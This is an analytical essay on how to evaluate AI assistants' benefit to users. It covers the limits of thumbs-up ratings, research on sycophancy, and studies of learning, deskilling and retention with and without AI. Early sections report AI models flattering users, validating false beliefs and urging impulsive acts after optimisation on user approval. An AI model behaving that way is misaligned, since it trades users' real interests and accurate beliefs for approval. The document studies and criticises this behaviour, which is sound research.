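OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 largely describes a proxy that failed when the model was optimised for it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in check. The company says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

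User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it, and the company followed their feedback. None of the tests it ran before release specifically measured sycophancy. An A/B test that uses thumbs ratings is a poor safeguard for a model trained on such ratings, because flattering replies can earn approval in both training and testing.

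OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It describes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but not with harm they never notice.

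In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs of both kinds of harm in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used an AI model to assess the "disempowerment potential" of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements taken over from the AI, or acting against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

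Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Where the text contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not really their own gave ratings well below average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

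People understandably give low ratings to what they regret and not to what they haven't noticed. However, the low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifier used regret as one sign of these cases. Sharma and colleagues also could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, where the most common severe form, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Ratings could therefore be a fair guide to most conversations and still mislead in these cases.

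Sharma and colleagues then tested whether optimising for predicted preferences would produce more disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies and had a Claude model answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best from varying numbers of these answers, with larger numbers giving stronger optimisation. The share of disempowering replies did not rise substantially, as it might have with raw thumbs ratings, but it did not fall substantially either. The lack of a substantial rise fits OpenAI's belief that its main reward had been restraining the effect of user feedback.

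None of this shows how the same people would have reacted to a less agreeable assistant. Finding that out requires an experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. It also reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The first version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments in detail.

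In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to treat their behaviour either as justified (the sycophantic model) or as unjustified. Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The figures below are the average answer with the sycophantic model minus the average with the other model.

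| Question | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

Participants described both models as objective or fair about equally often, so they apparently did not see the flattery for what it was.

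This is close to a direct test of the alignment myopia argument. But the comparison model was instructed to find fault with the participant, and a balanced adviser might have produced different results. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The other experiment partly avoids this second problem. It had 804 people imagine themselves in written disputes, each as the person Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read a sycophantic reply were 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship and rated the reply 0.64 points higher. However, the disputes were not their own. Both experiments also measured intentions straight after the reply, and neither checked whether participants later apologised or kept their friends. Longer trials have begun to address whether people go on preferring a flattering assistant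 over weeks of use.

### Estimates of time saved

People can misjudge even how long a task took. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

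The slowdown finding is out of date because AI tools have improved a great deal since. METR started a second trial in August 2025, which eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026),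 a reanalysis published on a forum, estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to push the estimate upward.

In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking two-thirds less time. This is far more than either group saved in the second trial, but the tools were newer and the trial had missed many of the keenest users, so the difference does not measure error in the self-reports. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI raised the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier finding in mind.

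The first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, but it did not compare two AI tools. If developers overestimate the time saved by every tool to about the same degree, their estimates would still be good enough for choosing the faster of two tools. Time is also only part of the benefit. Some developers in the second trial said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, which even accurate timing would not have measured.

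### The case for ratings

Speed is the most practical argument for in-session ratings. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every two to three months. By the end of a six-month trial, users would no longer have had the version being tested. Ratings arrive the same day, cost almost nothing and cover kinds of use that no researcher would have thought to test.

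User feedback also contains real information. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logs of a Chinese AI assistant and its users' feedback. They tested 26 language models on these cases and concluded that models can learn to predict user feedback. This is evidence that the feedback isn't mostly random, since random feedback would leave little to learn. But users who consistently preferred flattery would also give predictable feedback, so feedback could still be a poor measure of benefit for other reasons.

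Users are good at catching plain errors. Someone whose program crashes, or who asked for a table and got an essay, knows that something went wrong. OpenAI still calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means there was a problem. User feedback also helped end the sycophancy episode. After the release, the company spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and then began to withdraw the update.

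Ratings also let users judge for themselves, and they usually know better than a hired contractor why they asked. A developer who ignored ratings in favour of expert opinion would be open to the charge of paternalism, and the experts might not judge any better. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the April update, but they worried mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

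Respect for users' judgement is a weaker argument for acting on their first reaction than for acting on a later rating. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students who knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some users regretted messages they had been happy to send. A rating given a week later would still reflect the user's own judgement, but the user would have seen what came of the advice.

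Low ratings are more trustworthy than high ones. A complaint usually points to something the user noticed, whereas approval may come from a good answer or from a wrong one that pleases the user. Developers can therefore use complaints to find faults with fairly little risk. Training a model to maximize approval is riskier, especially without another reward to discourage flattery.

### Tasks on which ratings should track benefit

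A rating should be a good guide to benefit when the user can check the result before rating it and wants only that result. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the total is right. If they never need to write such formulas themselves, a later measurement would add little. The same goes for reformatting a list of references or shortening an email.

Many other requests meet this standard only in part.

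| Request | What the user can judge at once | What a rating may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program | Whether it runs and does what they wanted | Security flaws, and how hard it will be to change later |
| Answer a factual question | Whether the answer is clear and relevant | Whether it is true, if they had no idea beforehand |
| Explain a topic for an exam | Whether the explanation is easy to follow | What they can do without help on the day |
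| Advise on a quarrel | Whether they feel understood | The other person's side, and what happens to the relationship |
| Keep someone company | Whether they feel better now | Whether they see less of their friends |

A delayed rating would fix much of the problem in the first two rows, since people often discover bugs and false answers when they use what the assistant gave them. It would help less in the last three. A student may never find out how much they would have learned another way, and someone who has fallen out with a friend may keep believing the friend was to blame. For these requests, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on the user's impression of the assistant, such as a test taken without it or a record of time spent with other people.

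These predictions are based on the nature of each task. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues followed people for months to find out for which kinds of request the higher-rated reply was also more beneficial.

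## Performance with the AI and ability without it

The case for testing people without the assistant rests on a distinction that psychologists drew long before there were chatbots, between performance and learning.

Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice. Learning is a relatively permanent change in understanding or skill, and it shows in what people still know after a delay or can apply to other tasks. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed the research and concluded that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. People can learn without visibly improving during practice, or improve while learning little. Some ways of practising even raise one and lower the other. People often judge how much they will remember by how well they perform in practice.

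Bjork (2009) describes the difference in terms of memory. Storage strength is how well established a memory is, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at a given moment. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay, but most people have forgotten it a month later.

An AI assistant makes practice scores even harder to interpret, because they reflect what the student and the assistant can do together. To find the assistant's effect on students, researchers have to test them without it and give the same test to people who practised without it. Comparing the same students' scores before and after the assistant is removed isn't enough, because a drop doesn't mean it harmed their ability, just as reading worse without glasses doesn't mean the glasses harmed someone's eyes.

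Testing users without the AI right after practice removes its contribution to their performance, but the test still measures what is fresh in their minds. Evidence of lasting learning also requires delayed tests and new kinds of task.

### A trial in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn term of 2023, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; final version in PNAS, 2025). Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards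 students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in what students used during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat window running GPT-4 with an instruction to help the student solve the problem. The last had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers.

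The table gives average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two chatbot groups is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD). Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students with a textbook (the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance). Someone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were helping students learn.

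Bastani and colleagues infer that students copied GPT Base's answers without working through them. The chat logs support this, since students most often simply asked for the answer. Many of the answers were wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. The mistakes could also have taught students wrong methods, but the group's shortfall was not detectably larger on exam problems that matched the practice problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly.

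If copying was the cause, a more accurate chatbot would not have fixed the problem. Current models would answer nearly all of the practice questions correctly, which would raise practice scores but might not raise exam scores. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and also withheld them from students, so the trial can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of withholding answers.

Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

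The trial was spread over a term, but students took each exam at the end of the session in which they had practised. The four exams therefore measured the immediate effect of practising with a chatbot, not the effect of a term of chatbot use on students' mathematics.

### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals learning on the job may have more reason than schoolchildren to understand what they are doing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

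The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 SD. The paper's figure is 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, the AI group finished the coding task about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was in debugging, or working out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably gave them useful practice.

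Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the ones who asked about concepts may already have been better at learning new libraries.

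Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers may have had some sense of the difference, since those without AI reported learning more.

It can be hard to keep people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants in the no-AI group used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that participants were following the rules. Without such checks, scores meant to measure unaided ability may partly reflect help from AI.

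### Persistence after brief AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The researchers measured how often people solved problems and how often they gave up. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants worked on a series of fraction problems or reading questions, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments the researchers told them that their pay did not depend on their answers.

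The table shows averages for the last three problems, which nobody had AI for.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / no-AI group | Skipped: AI group / no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could solve three by copying. They therefore dropped many of the weakest participants from the no-AI group and kept similar people in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used a short test before any AI use to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could be due to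 chance.

The evidence that brief AI help lowers unaided scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up. The reading experiment found more skipping, but it was the smallest of the three experiments. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a helper and had nothing to gain by trying. People might skip less if the test counted towards a grade or came after a break. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They did not test this explanation, and they say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days.

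In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications. The two subgroups had done about equally well on the pretest, but this comparison is not randomised either.

### An experiment in which AI access helped

AI access can raise unaided scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed or forbade AI use. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.27 SD higher, and about three-quarters of the gain remained a week later. These students also broke the rules more often on the first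 test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of their lead.

The students with AI access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. In Turkey, GPT Base did the problem solving that the exam then tested. In this study, the AI could take over some of the drafting, which left more time to study the facts and concepts on the test. That can't be the full explanation, because a week later the AI group also wrote essays without AI that had better style and more relevant content. Another likely reason is that these students asked for explanations more often than for drafts. The result shows that practising with a chatbot doesn't always leave people less able to work alone.

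### Doctors after three months with AI

Students who copy answers may fail to gain a skill, and experienced professionals can lose one they already have, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling among 19 doctors at four clinics in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

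The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study. The clinics chose at random which days to use the software, but the study compared two periods, and patients in the later one were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the season, longer-term trends or other differences between patients could still explain it. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the result surprising and suspects that overreliance on AI was partly responsible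 (Fortune, 2025), but detection rates alone cannot confirm this.

A later study in Norway found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After it was removed, they did no better or worse than before they had it, when the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

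This study was not randomised either, since every doctor went through the three stages in the same order. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The interval is compatible with a moderate loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The studies also used different software and counted different growths. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, though they compared only six doctors.

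The evidence on months of use therefore comes from studies without randomisation, whose results conflict. The randomised experiments give better evidence about cause and effect, but they cover only minutes of practice at a time.

### The calculator objection

Even if people become less able to work without AI, it may not matter. Most adults are probably slower at long division than they would be without calculators, and few of them mind. The argument can be set out as follows:

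1. The user will have the AI whenever the task comes up.
2. With the AI, the result will be good enough even if the user lacks the skill.
3. The user has no other reason to want the skill, either for its own sake or as a basis for learning something else.
4. Losing the skill, or never gaining it, therefore costs the user nothing, and an evaluation only needs to measure performance with the AI.

For many tasks, all three premises are true. Practice also takes time that people could spend on something else, so even a useful skill may not be worth keeping. Someone who hands over one kind of work does not necessarily stop thinking. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes carrying out a step from governing the work. A person can leave the calculations to an AI and still decide what to calculate, what counts as a good answer and when to stop.

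Bastani and colleagues reply that chatbots cover a much wider range of intellectual work than calculators do and, unlike calculators, often give wrong answers. AI models have become much more accurate since the Turkish trial, so the second difference matters less now. Whether the objection holds depends on the task.

The user has to check the AI's work, but skill at checking prevents fewer mistakes as the AI improves. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 5% of the contracts it drafts, and a skilled user catches 60% of those mistakes. The user's skill prevents 30 bad contracts in every thousand. If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of its drafts contain a serious mistake, the same skill prevents 3 in every thousand. Whether the skill is still worth having depends on how much harm a bad contract does.

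Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to supervise AI, and that relying on AI may erode this expertise. But having the expertise is not enough, since the Turkish students presumably knew enough arithmetic to catch some of GPT Base's mistakes and still copied them. The most direct test of checking is to give people AI output with known mistakes and count how many they find. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes fairly close, because it concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. It left out questions on writing code because an AI can easily fix syntax errors. But if a second AI system checks the work better than the user can, the second premise may hold after all.

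**The user loses access to the AI.** This can happen in an exam, during an outage or in a new job where the employer forbids the tool. Whether the first premise fails badly enough to matter depends on how often this happens and what is at stake. Let g be the gain each time the user has the AI, l the loss each time they don't, and f the share of occasions without it. The user is worse off overall if

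f × l > (1 − f) × g, or equivalently f > g / (g + l).

With GPT Base, students gained 13.7 points in practice and lost 5.4 on the exam. If every occasion mattered equally, a user with these gains and losses would be worse off only if the AI were unavailable more than 72% of the time, which supports the objection. But if each occasion without the AI mattered 100 times as much as one with it, the threshold would fall to about 2.5%. Pilots rarely have to fly without an autopilot, but a mistake then can be fatal. Bastani and colleagues cite US Federal Aviation Administration advice that pilots should limit their use of autopilot so they can still fly safely when it fails. Students practice mainly to prepare for exams and later work, so higher scores during practice with AI may be worth very little.

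**The user values the skill for itself.** Someone who studies Spanish to talk to a grandmother would not be satisfied with a perfect translation app, and a chess player doesn't want a computer to choose the moves. The third premise is false for these people because of what they want, but other users may be glad never to do the task again.

The third premise also fails if people need the skill to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that students who haven't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra, even though fractions look like something people can leave to a machine. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test whether anyone's algebra suffered. They also worry about a loss of persistence, which would be more serious because people need persistence for tasks they never hand to an AI. So far, they have measured it only on the kinds of problem participants had just practised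 with AI.

### When to include an unaided test

An evaluation should include a test without the AI if many of the system's users will need the skill for something the AI won't do for them. They may have to work without the AI when the stakes are high, or catch mistakes that nobody else will catch. They may need the skill in order to learn another, or want to have it for its own sake. If none of this applies, as when a shop owner uses an assistant to lay out invoices, a test of performance with the AI is enough.

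The form of the test should depend on its purpose. Students preparing for an exam should take a supervised test under exam conditions. For programmers who review AI-written code, the test should be to find faults in such code with their usual work tools. In both cases, people who practised without the AI should take the same test under the same conditions. Evaluators should also report how both groups do on their ordinary tasks, since some users would reasonably accept a small loss of unaided ability for a large gain in what they can do with the AI.

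Before assigning participants to groups in a trial of a general-purpose assistant, researchers should ask them which skills they want to gain or keep. Everyone who names a skill should then take an unaided test of it, including people who never used the assistant.

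## Retention and transfer of what was gained

A student who does well on an unaided test right after practice may forget the material within a month, or may be able to solve only problems that look like the practice set. Retention is how much of a gain remains after a delay, and transfer is how far it carries over to tasks or settings other than those practised. A system can produce one without the other. For example, a traveller might permanently remember the sentences a phrasebook app taught them but be unable to form new ones.

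### The testing effect

Which of two study methods works better can depend on whether the test comes five minutes or a week later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 undergraduates read two short passages. Each student then reread one passage and, for the other, wrote down as much as they could remember, with no feedback. Students who took the final test five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. Students who took it a week later recalled 42% of the reread passage and 56% of the practised one.

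A second experiment, with 180 students, divided the study time into four periods. Before leaving, students predicted on a scale from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week.

| Study method | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Predicted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

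After a week, the groups ranked in the opposite order from their ranking after five minutes, although the gap between 56% and 61% could be due to chance. Students who only read the passage got through it about 14 times, while those who spent three periods recalling it had read it between three and four times, so more exposure to the text can't explain why the students who recalled it remembered more. Retrieving something from memory makes it easier to remember later, which psychologists call the testing effect.

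A researcher who relied on either the results after five minutes or the students' own predictions would have recommended the method with the worst result a week later.

The same thing could happen in a comparison of two AI assistants. Suppose one explains a topic again whenever the user asks, and the other asks the user to explain it back. The first assistant's users might score higher on a test at the end of the session but lower a month later. Roediger and Karpicke did not establish this, since they tested memory for short passages after a week at most. But their results are a good reason to time the test by when users will need what they learned, because rereading notes is the better choice for someone with an exam in ten minutes.

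### Fade-out

The effects of educational programs often shrink after the programs end, which researchers call fade-out. One way to express it is as the share of the gain that remains:

share retained = benefit at the later date / benefit at the end of the program.

The share of a gain that users keep can depend on the unit of measurement. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that students with AI access led by 7.2 percentage points on the first test and by 3.9 points a week later, so they kept 54% of their lead. Measured in standard deviations, the lead fell from 0.28 to 0.21, so they kept 75%. The percentages differ because scores varied less on the second test, which made each percentage point a larger fraction of a standard deviation. The share is also unreliable when the first effect is small, because a slight error in that effect changes the share a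 lot.

A group's lead can shrink because its members forget what they gained or because the other group catches up. Suppose tutored students average 60 at the end of the school year and other students average 50, and a year later the gap is only 2 points on a test with the same scale. If the averages are now 52 and 50, the tutored students have forgotten most of what they gained. If they are 70 and 68, the tutored students have kept learning and the others have caught up, perhaps because the next year's teacher went over the same material with everyone. In a trial of an AI assistant, the comparison group may also catch up because some of its members have started using one.

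The choice of scale can produce fade-out too. If a lead stays at 5 points while the standard deviation of students' scores grows from 10 points to 20, the effect size falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though nobody has forgotten anything or caught up.

If users forget, occasional refresher practice might preserve the gain. If the others catch up, the program brought the users' learning forward by some months, which is still valuable to a student whose exam fell within those months. To tell which happened, researchers need each group's average at both dates, on tests with a common scale, and not just the difference between the groups.

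*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) reports a pattern that looks like forgetting. At first, students who used ChatGPT or Google did better on tasks testing knowledge and understanding than students who used an electronic textbook. Three weeks later, their scores had fallen to about the textbook group's level.

### A homework system after one year

ASSISTments is a free online system for mathematics homework. Students work on problems on paper and type in their answers, and the program immediately marks each one right or wrong and offers hints. Teachers get a report of every student's answers and can use it to go over common mistakes in class. The program also retests students at intervals on skills they have already mastered, so it makes some use of the testing effect.

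Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, followed students for a year after they had used the system. They paired 63 North Carolina schools by their students' backgrounds and earlier results, and randomly assigned 32 to use ASSISTments in seventh grade (about age 12 or 13). Teachers practised with the system in 2018–19, and the researchers followed the students those teachers taught in 2019–20 until the state mathematics test at the end of eighth grade.

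The Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement* found that, among 5,991 students, those from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than those from the other schools, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. In the ASSISTments schools, 21.5% of students met the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8% in the others.

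This is good evidence of a lasting benefit, but the share of the original gain it represents is unknown, because schools closed in March 2020 during the pandemic and the state cancelled the test that would have measured the immediate effect. Only 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments kept using it remotely. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), a US government review of the trial, lists a different test at the end of seventh grade, on which the two groups did not differ significantly. A small effect can easily be significant on one test and not on another, so this result does not show that the benefit appeared only later. An earlier trial in Maine had found an effect of 0.22 SD in seventh grade. If the effect in North Carolina was as large, a little under half of it remained.

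It's also uncertain whether the whole difference came from using ASSISTments in seventh grade. By eighth grade the students had moved on to new topics and no longer used it, according to The Hechinger Report's *The value of one-size-fits-all math homework*. But Feng and colleagues note that eighth-grade teachers were free to use it, and the comparison schools gained access to it in the summer of 2020. Any eighth-grade use would have widened the later gap if it was mostly in the original ASSISTments schools, or narrowed it if it was mostly in the comparison schools.

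### ChatGPT and a surprise test after 45 days

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) has the longest delay before testing of the randomised studies of ChatGPT and memory described here. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT as they liked. The others could use textbooks, lecture notes and ordinary web searches, but no AI. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students back without telling them why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions.

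Students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD. Barcaui argues that ChatGPT saved students the effort that makes knowledge last, and draws curves in which the ChatGPT group forgets faster. But Barcaui didn't test students at the end of the two weeks, and drew the curves by assuming that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate.

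The trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, although the numbers from the two groups were nearly equal. Barcaui did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics, so it partly tested material that the student had not presented.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite after a week, and one likely reason is the time students spent. In their experiment, the two groups spent about the same time learning. Barcaui's students chose how long to work, and those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on average while the others spent 5.8. An assistant can help people learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less if they use it to finish sooner.

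Barcaui estimates that the gap would have been 6.5 percentage points instead of 11 if both groups had studied for the same time. That estimate is less certain than the 11-point gap, because students who chose to study longer may also have differed in motivation or ability. The 11-point gap is also more relevant to a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use it. Whether the time saved was worth the gap depends on how the student used those two and a half hours.

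How students used the AI probably matters as well. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and they kept their gains a week later. Another 9% had it do the work. They got higher marks on their first essays than students without AI, but had lost this advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised, and the second group is very small.

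*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is an observational study of mathematics problems that students worked on before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, but only when unsupervised. On later supervised tests, they did worse on these kinds of problem than students had before the release. The timing suggests that students had been getting answers from AI and not retaining the method. However, the study infers AI use from the faster work, so other changes in how students did their homework could have contributed.

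### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when a new task closely resembles the practised one, and far when it differs greatly. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci made this distinction more precise in 2002 by listing six ways the context of a test can differ from the context of learning. The table applies their list to an invented example, a student who learns to calculate discounts in class with an AI tutor.

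| Dimension | Nearer | Further |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discounts on other goods | Concentrations in chemistry |
| Place | The same classroom | A shop |
| Time | The next day | The next year |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | Choosing a phone contract |
| Company | Working alone, as before | Working in a group |
| Form | Typed questions | Prices that someone reads aloud |

A test can closely resemble the practised task in some respects and differ greatly in others, so "far transfer" means little until a researcher specifies the differences. In this scheme, retention is transfer across time. Removing the AI also changes the context, so even an unaided test on the practised problems involves a little transfer.

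Barnett and Ceci also considered what a person has learned and what the test demands. The person may have learned a fixed procedure or a general principle, and the test may measure speed, accuracy or choice of approach. It may also tell people which method to use or leave them to recognise and recall it themselves. This last difference is especially important for AI assistants, because a student who pastes in a problem and asks for help usually learns from the first line of the reply that it is, say, a percentage problem. The student may then do well on a worksheet headed "Percentages", but a test that mixes several kinds of problem would show whether they can tell which kind each one is.

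### Test alignment

In education, a test is well aligned with a program if it covers what the program taught. (This is unrelated to AI alignment.) Research on tutoring systems shows that a program's measured effect can depend heavily on how well the test is aligned with it.

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with ordinary teaching. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th, and students with the tutoring system did better in 46 of the 50. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used only tests researchers or teachers had written for the purpose, but 0.13 SD in the nine that used only standardised tests, such as state examinations.

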